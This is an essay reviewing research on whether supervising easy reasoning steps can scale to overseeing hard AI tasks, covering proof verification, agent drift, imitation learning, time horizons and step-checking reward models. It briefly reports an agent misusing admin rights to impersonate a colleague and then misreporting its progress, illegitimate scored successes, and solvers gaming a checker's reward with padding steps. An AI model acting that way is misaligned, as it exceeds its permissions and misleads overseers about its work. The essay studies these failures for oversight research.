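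*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) provides some evidence against a special role for unfamiliar steps. The mix of errors was similar across models and depended little on problem difficulty. The most common errors were faulty logic, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and missing parts, and single steps often lacked rigour. If harder problems mainly introduced a new cause of failure, one might expect the mix to change. But these are shares of failed proofs, so they can stay the same while failures become more frequent. An unfamiliar step could also lead to a vague argument.

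Models don't always fail at hard proofs for lack of new ideas, either. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests research-level proofs and includes results for models from 2026, the mathematicians who wrote the questions also classified the answers. They found some real creativity in more than half of GPT-5.4's solutions, but logical errors were the most common fault across models and appeared in 40 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's responses.

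A more direct test would use the first error in each proof, which *FaithSieve* (2026) and similar work try to locate. Everything before that error is a correct prefix. Researchers could then compare the share of standard moves that are first errors with the share of unusual moves that are. They would also need to match the moves for difficulty, which is harder in proofs than in toy arithmetic.

### The AI proofs of 2026

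On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes. Alpöge found the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) counts around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Many are presumably formal versions of known results, but the argument as a whole was new. A very long chain can therefore succeed even when it includes intermediate results that nobody had written down before.

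But the number of lines is a poor guide to difficulty. Five days later, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. According to Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it proves the same five theorems.

The proof also contains what looks like a new kind of step. Maier explains that this step derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a related theorem about curves by using polynomials with a zero repeated many times at the same point. This repetition has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. The decisive idea was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, a known tool for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge credits the idea to Claude. Models can therefore supply unexpected constructions. However, this one joins two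 existing methods, so it may be closer to a rare link between clusters than to something wholly outside the training data.

None of this shows that training on easy problems was enough, since search and expert guidance clearly played a part. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of steering the work towards a promising case before Claude took the lead. The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced.

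Other proofs needed less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine's comparison between Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. A single prompt doesn't rule out search, because a system can try and discard many approaches before it answers. Anthropic says that subagents, or separate instances of Claude, worked on another result about the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis. They reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch.

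Claude must also have had access to difficult mathematics. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude could have learned this material in training or looked it up, but either way it didn't start from easy examples alone. Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths* says that AI researchers needed Lean's large library of advanced mathematics to train other models, such as AlphaProof.

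The 2026 proofs show that unfamiliar intermediate results don't always stop a model. But they don't test whether supervision of easy steps would have produced the same ability, because a finished proof contains no record of which problems the model practised on during reinforcement learning or how many attempts failed along the way.

### What a proof checker changes

The kernel, the small program at Lean's core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. These rules are the same for a statement about even numbers and one about a newly defined object. The kernel isn't trained on data, so it doesn't become unreliable on unfamiliar statements, as a learned judge of proofs may.

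Checking each step greatly reduces how reliable the model has to be. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and its attempts are independent. Without a checker, it has practically no chance of completing 1,000 steps. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the model can try each step up to 20 times, it fails at a given step about one time in a million and has a 99.9 percent chance of completing all 1,000. If an unfamiliar state lowers its accuracy to 1 percent, it needs about 1,400 attempts at that step to reach the same failure rate, and if its accuracy there is zero, more attempts don't help.

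A checker also limits the shift caused by the model's own errors. A false lemma can't enter the accepted part of the proof, so later steps never build on one. Once the kernel has accepted a lemma, the model can use its statement and ignore its proof, which keeps the relevant part of the state small, much as the recursive format did for long sums. The model also can't skip a difficult step by writing "clearly, X holds". It has to prove X or leave a visible placeholder, written "sorry" in Lean. Maier reports that a text search of the Riemann proof found no "sorry".

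The kernel doesn't supply the missing idea. If a model never tries multiplying the primes and adding 1, it can go on proving true statements about primes forever, and the kernel will accept them all. A rejection shows that an attempt was invalid, but not whether to repair the step or look for a different construction.

The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats this as a separate check. Experts had examined the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several programs then checked the proof itself, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. The communities certified the result within a day, though Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge,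 could explain the whole argument at the time.

The kernel's rejections could also show whether unfamiliar states make steps less reliable, but the finished file contains only the attempts that worked. If a developer kept every attempt, researchers could compare the first-attempt success rate for lemmas about standard objects with the rate for lemmas about objects the proof introduced. Among lemmas of similar difficulty, a lower rate for the introduced objects would point to unfamiliarity as the cause.

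## Do long agent trajectories drift into unfamiliar states?

Agents trained to imitate expert runs do reach states unlike those in their training, and in one set of software problems the gap widened for most of the run. This drift comes from the agents' own behaviour, and training them on the states they reach makes them more successful. These results don't show whether a harder task would lead even a flawless agent into unfamiliar states. Agents also get feedback that a plain chain of thought lacks, such as failed tests and error messages, which can help them recover.

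### History and environment

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and used them to rename its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

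By then the run had gone wrong in two places. The history contained a message that the agent mistook for a question to Alex, and the chat system contained an account with the wrong name. Correcting one would not have corrected the other. The agent's next step depends on both the history, which the model reads, and the environment, which determines what each command does and returns. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, count both as part of the state. A software agent may take up to 80 turns to fix a bug, and each turn adds reasoning, a command and its output to the history.

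The environment can be in a bad state even though the history looks normal. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5 agent that tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed but printed nothing, just as it would have if it had succeeded. The agent built an entire website in the wrong folder and saw no error until step 23. Until then its history looked routine, so practice with strange-looking states would probably not have helped.

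### The cost of a first mistake

In the simplest form of imitation learning, a student model learns to predict what an expert does in the states that the expert reaches. Suppose the student errs with probability ε at each of those states and the task takes T steps. Its first mistake may lead to a state that the training data don't cover, and in the worst case every remaining step is then wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and such a mistake costs T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives at most

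ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

wrong steps, which is on the order of εT². Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trace this result to work by Ross and Bagnell from 2010.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a year later. It works in rounds:

1. The expert and the student take turns at random, with the expert choosing each action with probability β.
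2. At every state they reach, the expert also shows what it would do there, even if the student is the one acting.
3. The student trains on all the examples collected so far.
4. The next round uses a smaller β, so the states come more and more from the student's own behaviour.

If this reduces the student's error rate to ε on the states it reaches itself, the expected number of wrong steps is only εT.

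With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, a student trained on its own states makes 0.1 wrong steps on average. A student trained only on the expert's states could make as many as 4.9. Over 200 steps, the first figure doubles to 0.2 and the second almost quadruples to 18.8.

These figures count wrong steps, not failed tasks. Both students have the same 90.5 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, because they differ only in what happens after the first mistake. The εT² result is a worst case, since a student may act correctly in a state it has never seen. Even DAgger can't guarantee success after an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

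### Measured drift between student and expert

Lauffer and colleagues measured how far real agents drift. They studied two open student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained to fix software by imitating runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked 10 software problems at random and collected 50 runs from each model. At every turn, they passed the history so far through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 4,096 numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

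They then took samples of ten histories from the same turn, fitted a normal distribution to each sample, and calculated the Fréchet distance between the student's distribution and the expert's. If each history were a single number, with mean m_1 and standard deviation s_1 for the student and m_2 and s_2 for the expert, the square of this distance would be

(m_1 − m_2)² + (s_1 − s_2)²

The distance is therefore large if the two models' typical histories differ, or if one model's runs vary much more than the other's.

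The distance between student and expert dipped until about turn 10, climbed steeply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. When Lauffer and colleagues compared random samples of the expert's own runs with each other, the distance stayed very low, so longer histories alone don't explain the rise.

The measure exaggerates the drift in some ways. An agent that opens the wrong file at turn 12 still has that file in its history at turn 40, even if it has since found the right one. Runs also end at different times, so late turns come only from the longer runs, and a student's longest runs may be the ones where it got stuck. A student can also move away from the expert without making an error, by taking a different but equally good route. This counts as step-level shift only if the student's next steps become less reliable.

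More importantly, the experiment compares a student with an expert, not hard tasks with easy ones. Both models worked on the same ten problems, so any unfamiliar state caused by the problem itself appears in both sets of histories and doesn't add to the distance between them. The experiment therefore shows drift caused by the model's own behaviour but gives no evidence about whether the task causes shift.

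Applying the corrected-prefix test to agents would provide such evidence. An expert such as Claude could work on a problem for 20 turns before the student took over, and researchers could check whether the student's next step is less reliable on harder problems.

### Training on the agent's own states

Lauffer and colleagues used the opposite handover to create training data. The student starts a run, and the expert takes over at a randomly chosen turn, no later than turn 30. They call this an on-policy expert correction. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert found and fixed it. The team kept only runs that ended with working code, and trained the student only on the expert's part.

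The agents attempted to fix the 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The 32-billion-parameter student initially fixed 31.2 percent. Training on 3,000 ordinary expert runs raised this to 36.0 percent, while training on 961 corrected runs and 961 ordinary ones raised it to 39.0 percent. Using 2,000 ordinary runs instead of 961 in the combined set raised it to 40.0 percent. The smaller student improved from 13.3 to 17 percent on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite.

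The gains suggest that the drift did some harm, since the corrected runs teach the student how to handle situations it gets itself into. But the corrected runs also leave out the expert's opening turns, so the training concentrates on later work such as writing and testing a fix, which could explain part of the improvement. If drift grows along the run, later handovers should help more. Success did rise in that order, from 31 percent after training on handovers at turns 0 to 6, to 32.4 percent for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6 percent for turns 16 to 30, but the difference between the lowest and highest rates is only eight bugs.

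Training a student on states it reaches itself doesn't help unless the data also shows good actions in those states. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the larger student on its own turns as well as the expert's, success fell back to 31.8 percent, even though every run used for training had ended in working code.

Li and colleagues applied DAgger more directly by letting the student and teacher alternate within a run and recording the teacher's choice at every turn. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a larger Qwen3 coding model. The table shows the share of bugs each student fixed in 466 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

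| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student does the whole run and the teacher scores its choices. DAgger beat this method by 3.9 and 3.6 points, but both methods train on the student's own states, so that difference doesn't measure the value of training on those states. DAgger's advantage over plain imitation, 4.4 and 6.4 points, is more relevant. On-policy distillation gained only 0.5 points over imitation for the smaller student. Li and colleagues explain that a weak student's runs often go wrong early, so the teacher ends up scoring choices in hopeless situations. Reinforcement learning also trains on the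 student's own states, but here it had only 293 training tasks and learned only from whether each run succeeded.

Li and colleagues also compared the 4B student with the teacher at the states the student reached on 100 tasks. They used reverse KL divergence, which is zero when both models give every next token the same probability and grows when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Under plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to 0.126. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This measure is closer to per-step accuracy than the distance between histories is, because it compares the two models at the same state. But it's averaged over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the student gets worse as a run goes on. It also measures agreement with the teacher, which may itself be wrong.

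### Where errors enter

Zhao, Li and their colleagues found that agents' fatal errors came early, whereas they should come late if agents failed mainly by slowly drifting into unfamiliar states. They collected runs from seven 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with three versions of the software that connects the model to its tools. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, and two people checked them. In the 1,184 failed runs, the median run lasted 27 steps, and the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

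The median decisive error can come early even if early steps are no less reliable than later ones. Suppose an agent has a constant 8.4 percent chance of making the decisive error at each step. The error then occurs at step 12 on average, with a median of step 8, close to the observed average of 11.9 and median of 7. This rough comparison is not from Zhao and colleagues, and it ignores differences between tasks. The early errors suggest that a long, unusual history is seldom needed for a run to fail.

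Most of the causes don't look like unfamiliarity either. In 57.9 percent of failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed and ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common error, at 30.7 percent, was acting on an unchecked assumption. For example, one Gemini agent read a message that the program sudo was missing, concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and put the folder somewhere else. Another 24.0 percent of runs failed because the agent lacked knowledge of the subject or the tools. Shift caused by the task would be most likely to appear in these runs. Testing for this would require comparing harder and easier tasks and checking which tools the models knew from training.

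Wang, Wen and their colleagues looked at 95 failed multi-agent runs, mostly on research questions. Here too the fault entered early, at a median of 18 percent through the run. In 37 of 88 runs it came before the step that human readers had marked as decisive, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption. Claude did all the annotation and no human checked a sample, although Claude's labels fell within one step of the earlier human labels in 59 percent of cases.

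In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept reusing the same false information. Each later step may be reasonable given that information, just as Serval's model kept counting properly from a wrong number. A cluster of wrong steps therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has become less reliable. In 34 runs there was also a second fault that did not follow from the first, and in 8 of these the second fault was in the software around the agents. Some second faults would occur even if the error rate stayed constant, so testing whether one mistake makes an unrelated one more likely requires comparing the rate of new mistakes before and after the first.

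Some long runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model's steps. Wang, Wen and their colleagues scanned 58 runs of one system and found that a model provider's content filter had stopped 26 of them. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### Returning to familiar states

The εT² argument assumes that an agent never recovers from an error. If it can recover, the number of steps it spends off course grows more slowly. For example, if the agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent needs five steps on average to get back on course, it spends about 0.5 of its first 100 steps off course and about 5 of its first 1,000. Without recovery, the figures would be 4.9 and 368.

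Agents often recover from errors. Among the 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, 71 percent included at least one error that the agent later corrected, and successful recoveries took a median of five steps. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74 and 72 percent), but the agent responded to at least one such signal in 92 percent of the successful runs and only 37 percent of the failed ones. Part of this gap may reflect task difficulty, since errors are easier to act on in easier tasks.

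A test result or error message helps because it comes from outside the model. A failing test may name the faulty function, and fixing a named function is a routine step even at turn 60. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, report that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without such outside information. They also stress the importance of the harness, the software that runs the tools, stores notes and handles retries. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 percent of tasks with one harness and 40 percent with another, so a poor result on long tasks may reflect the harness as much as the model.

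Notes and summaries can make a late state look like an early one. If the harness replaces 100 turns of history with a paragraph on what remains to be done, the next step resembles the start of a short task, much as the recursive format turned an 11-digit sum into a 10-digit one. But there is no exact rule for what to keep when summarizing a natural-language task. A summary that included the mistaken claim "Alex has been asked" would carry the error forward without the evidence against it.

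In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the bad state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the old one. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often such responses work.

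Restoring agents to an earlier point has similar limits. The annotator judged that restoring them to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it has done elsewhere, and a restarted agent may make the same payment twice.

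### Time horizons and the failure rate

The best-known figures on long tasks are METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from March 2026, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 percent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long. METR added longer tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6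 months.

If an agent's steps got worse as it drifted, its success rate should fall faster with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. The published figures point the other way. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026 that put the best public models' 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours and their 80 percent horizon at about 1.5 hours. With a constant failure rate, the horizon formula would give an 80 percent horizon of

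12 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 3.9 hours

The models therefore fail more often on fairly short tasks, relative to long ones, than a constant failure rate would imply. The uncertainty is large, since the 50 percent figure could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. Reviewers also judged that at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate.

Even a precise version of this result wouldn't rule out drift, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can hide a rising failure rate, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* showed. METR's own results confirm that its tasks are such a mixture. METR runs each task six times. On tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chances depended only on task length, with a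 constant failure rate, all six attempts would succeed on fewer than 7 percent of these tasks.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. If models failed at a constant rate per minute, a model that solves 99 percent of 3-minute tasks would solve only about 90 percent of 30-minute ones, which doesn't fit the flat stretch. The mismatch may come more from using human minutes to measure difficulty than from what happens inside a run.

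The times humans take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how many steps an agent takes. METR notes that agents usually take fewer actions than people and can often write code in one go that a person would build up gradually, so a task that takes a person five hours may produce a fairly short trajectory. The growth in horizons shows that drift hasn't set a fixed limit on how long a task agents can complete, but not whether agents now make fewer mistakes, recover from more of them or have trained on a wider range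 of states.

Feedback may be part of the explanation. METR's earlier tasks all had results that a program could check, while the November update includes some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent designing an evaluation gets no error message when the design is poor, so it may not notice that it has gone off course. But developers find it harder to train models on tasks whose results they can't check, which could also explain the gap. Hiding the test results and error messages in ordinary coding tasks, and changing nothing else, would show how much agents depend on them.

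## Does supervising easy steps suffice for overseeing hard tasks?

Supervising easy steps helps with hard tasks, but on present evidence it isn't enough by itself. Models trained on easy questions get better at hard ones, though the benefit tends to shrink as the gap in difficulty grows. The ability to check reasoning also carries over in part, but models that learn it miss more mistakes in olympiad problems than in school ones. The oversight argument has three premises: people can label easy steps reliably, hard tasks consist of such steps, and a model trained on the labels will handle such steps wherever they occur. Most of the experiments bear on the third premise, and few examine single steps.

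### Solvers trained on easy questions

The most encouraging results for solvers date from 2024, when Hase and colleagues found that easy examples were almost as useful as hard ones. They gave a model either easy or hard examples, tested it on hard questions, and compared both results with its accuracy without any examples. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, is

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

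where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. It is 100 percent if easy examples help as much as hard ones and zero if they don't help at all.

Their main model, Llama-2-70B, had only eight or ten examples in its prompt. It recovered between 70 and 100 percent of the gap on science questions, general knowledge and GSM8K's word problems. The easy GSM8K problems took two or three steps, and the hard ones took six to eleven. The share recovered fell when the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57 percent.

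In a simulation with science questions, training on high-school questions with 10 percent wrong labels gave better results on college questions than training on college questions with 20 percent wrong labels. This supports the reasoning behind premise 1, that reliable labels on easy tasks can be more useful than less reliable labels on hard ones.

The share of the gap recovered can be high even when accuracy is low. Suppose a model answers 50 percent of hard questions correctly without examples, 54 percent with easy examples and 55 percent with hard ones. The easy examples recover 80 percent of the gap, but the model still gets 46 percent of the questions wrong. Hase and colleagues also think that the examples brought out knowledge the model already had rather than teaching it new skills. Llama-2's initial training included a great deal of difficult material, possibly including some of the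 test questions. The result therefore supports premise 3 for steps the model already partly knows, but provides little evidence about steps missing from all of its training.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They ranked questions by how hard language models find them, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

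P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and if ability is higher by 2, it is 88 percent. Kordi and colleagues estimated both quantities from the public test results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

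Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training data. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on nearby groups but much worse on the harder half. The pattern varied between datasets. On GSM8K, the gains carried over across difficulty levels moderately well for Qwen2.5 models but mostly didn't for Llama models. On a set of school science questions, training made almost no difference, regardless of the gap in difficulty.

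### Hard for people or hard for models

The two studies may disagree because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures are often only weakly related to how hard a question is for a model. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A model trained on many textbooks may answer a college question easily but have trouble counting letters.

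Both studies could be right if school grade had nothing to do with difficulty for models. The third-grade and college questions would then contain the same mix of easy and hard questions for models, and training on either set would work about equally well. The supervision gap recovered would be close to 100 percent, even if nothing carried over from questions that models find easy to those they find hard.

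This is probably only part of the explanation. Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell as hardness rose on every measure Hase and colleagues used, so those measures tracked difficulty for the model to some extent. Their results also held for a measure based on how well smaller models learned to answer each question.

The studies differ in other ways too. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of models that already followed instructions, on groups as small as about 130 questions for GSM8K. Such fine-tuning can damage abilities a model already has, while putting a few examples in a prompt leaves the model unchanged. They also compared each model with its earlier self, not with one trained on hard questions, so their results don't show what share of the gap was recovered. Applying both measures of difficulty to the same models, with the same training, would show how much the choice of measure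 matters.

Both kinds of difficulty matter for oversight. Difficulty for humans determines which tasks people can label, and difficulty for models is closer to premise 3. The most worrying tasks would be hard for both people and models. Neither study measured the accuracy of individual steps, so the decline with distance could come from harder steps, longer chains or unfamiliar states.

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that the difficulty of the training problems matters little within a moderate range. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, by Sun and colleagues, splits MATH's five levels into easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and hard ones (levels 4 and 5). A 7-billion-parameter model that imitated solutions to easy problems solved 14.9 percent of the hard test problems, and one that imitated solutions to hard problems solved 15.3 percent. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in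 LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training sets of 2,000 problems from levels 3, 4 and 5. The resulting models solved 72.4, 73.0 and 73.7 percent of a 500-problem test set that covers all levels, so the first and last differ by six or seven problems.

### Why a checker might do better, and why it might not

A checker is given the proposed step and doesn't have to find it. The substitution x = t − 2/t in OMEGA's fifth-degree equation is hard to find, but checking it takes only school algebra. The checker may therefore be able to split a step that is new to the solver into several familiar ones, so premise 2 can be true for checking even when it is false for solving.

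The advantage of checking over solving depends on the step. To check how a column total of 700 splits into a digit and a carry, a checker must do the same division as the solver, so a checker trained only on five-digit factors has no obvious advantage over a solver with the same training. Checking should help most when the hard part is choosing a step, and least when it is carrying one out.

Checking a step can also require reading more than the step itself. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that p may stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another. A line that divides p by 2 and treats the result as a fraction between 0 and 1 can look fine on its own, but a checker needs the definition of p from many lines earlier to tell whether it makes sense. In longer solutions, more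 steps can depend on distant text in this way.

The solver's style is a third source of step-level shift for a checker. Zhu and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar questions, which come from a harder or different set of problems, from unfamiliar steps, which come from a different solver. In their example, GPT-4o analyses a puzzle about five numbers, a large Qwen model sets up equations for it, and a small Qwen model tries out cases. A checker trained on one model's solutions can therefore encounter unfamiliar states even when a better model solves an easy problem correctly.

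The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues that shows the effect of changing only the text. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3 to 65.7 percent, while translating the questions into other languages lowered it only to 70.3 percent. Random words are a crude stand-in for a new style, since replacing words can also remove information the reward model needs.

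Style can also change because of the checker. When developers reward a solver for steps that the checker approves, the solver learns to write such steps. Liu and colleagues report that models trained this way often add many correct but unnecessary steps, which raise the reward without improving the answers.

### Choosing solutions with a checker trained on easy problems

To test whether supervising easy steps is enough, Sun and colleagues trained process reward models on steps from easy MATH problems and used them to judge solutions to hard ones. The solver wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model estimated the chance that each step was right. They multiplied these estimates to score each solution, then chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score.

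This weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter solver and an easy-trained checker reached 52.5 percent on the whole test set, compared with 46.0 percent for a majority vote among 256 solutions. Sun and colleagues conclude that checkers carry over from easy to hard problems better than solvers do.

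They also used the checker's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where it could grade attempts at hard problems without human labels. The next table converts the reported percentages for one set of 7-billion-parameter models into numbers of problems solved.

| Training of the solver | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 105 | 39 |
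| Adding reinforcement learning on final answers to easy problems | 121 | 40 |
| Adding reinforcement learning on all problems, with the checker's scores | 128 | 42 |

The last model solved 34.0 percent of all the problems, while a model that had imitated solutions from every level solved 31.4 percent. Supervision on easy problems therefore beat a simpler method, imitation, that used problems of every level. But the last model solved 26 more problems than the first, and only 3 of those were hard. When the team used human step labels instead of automatic ones, 7 of the 48 additional problems were hard. The reinforcement learning results are much weaker evidence about hard problems than the voting results.

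The voting results support premise 3 for one use of a checker, choosing among finished solutions. A checker can help with this even if it misjudges many steps, as long as it scores right answers somewhat higher than wrong ones on average. A person who wants to know whether a particular step is sound needs accurate step judgments, but Sun and colleagues deliberately measured final answers instead. All the checkers in their voting tests had learned from easy problems, so the results don't show how much a checker trained on hard steps would add.

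A smaller experiment with programming problems gave similar results. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems fully solved 6.0 percent of interview-level problems when it wrote one program for each. This rose to 10.7 percent when a checker, also trained on introductory problems, chose the best of 16 programs. On competition problems, the number solved rose from 1 to 3 out of 100. The checker scored whole programs, so these results provide no evidence about single steps.

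### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests step judgments directly. It contains 3,400 solutions written by 12 open models, and experts marked the first wrong step in each or confirmed that there was none. The problems range in difficulty from GSM8K through MATH to two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A checker gets a flawed solution right only if it identifies the first wrong step. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a checker that approves everything scores zero.

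| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The first two are process reward models, and the others are general models that read the solution and write a critique. PRM800K contains human labels on about 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH problems. The checker trained on it scored 18 points lower on Omni-MATH than on MATH, so its judgments carried over only in part. The score of OpenAI's o1-mini dropped far less. OpenAI probably trained it on difficult problems too, so its score shows that a model can check olympiad steps fairly well, but it doesn't show that training on labels for easy steps is enough.

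Zhu and colleagues give separate figures for flawed and correct solutions, which show that the PRM800K checker's decline came mostly from missing errors or marking them in the wrong place. Their breakdown omits the GSM8K figure for errors, but it can be calculated from the other two numbers.

| Result for the PRM800K checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions it fully accepted | 95.3% | 90.1% | 87.3% | 86.3% |
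| Flawed solutions where it found the first error | 53% | 48.0% | 35.7% | 29.8% |

The checker's accuracy on correct solutions drops slightly after GSM8K, mostly because the solutions are longer. Correct solutions average 6.0 steps on MATH, 8.7 on OlympiadBench and 7.4 on Omni-MATH. If the checker was equally reliable on every step, it accepted about 98 percent of correct steps on all three sets. (This calculation is not from either team.) Measured by per-step accuracy on correct prefixes, it barely got worse at recognising good steps.

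The missed errors must have been harder for the checker to recognise, because solution length doesn't explain them. On the olympiad sets, many first errors come within the first few steps, and a checker that accepts 98 percent of correct steps accepts five in a row about 90 percent of the time. The errors may have been unlike those in PRM800K, or they may have been subtler, since an unstated assumption is harder to spot than a wrong sum. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to plant errors of the same kind and size in solutions to easy and hard problems.

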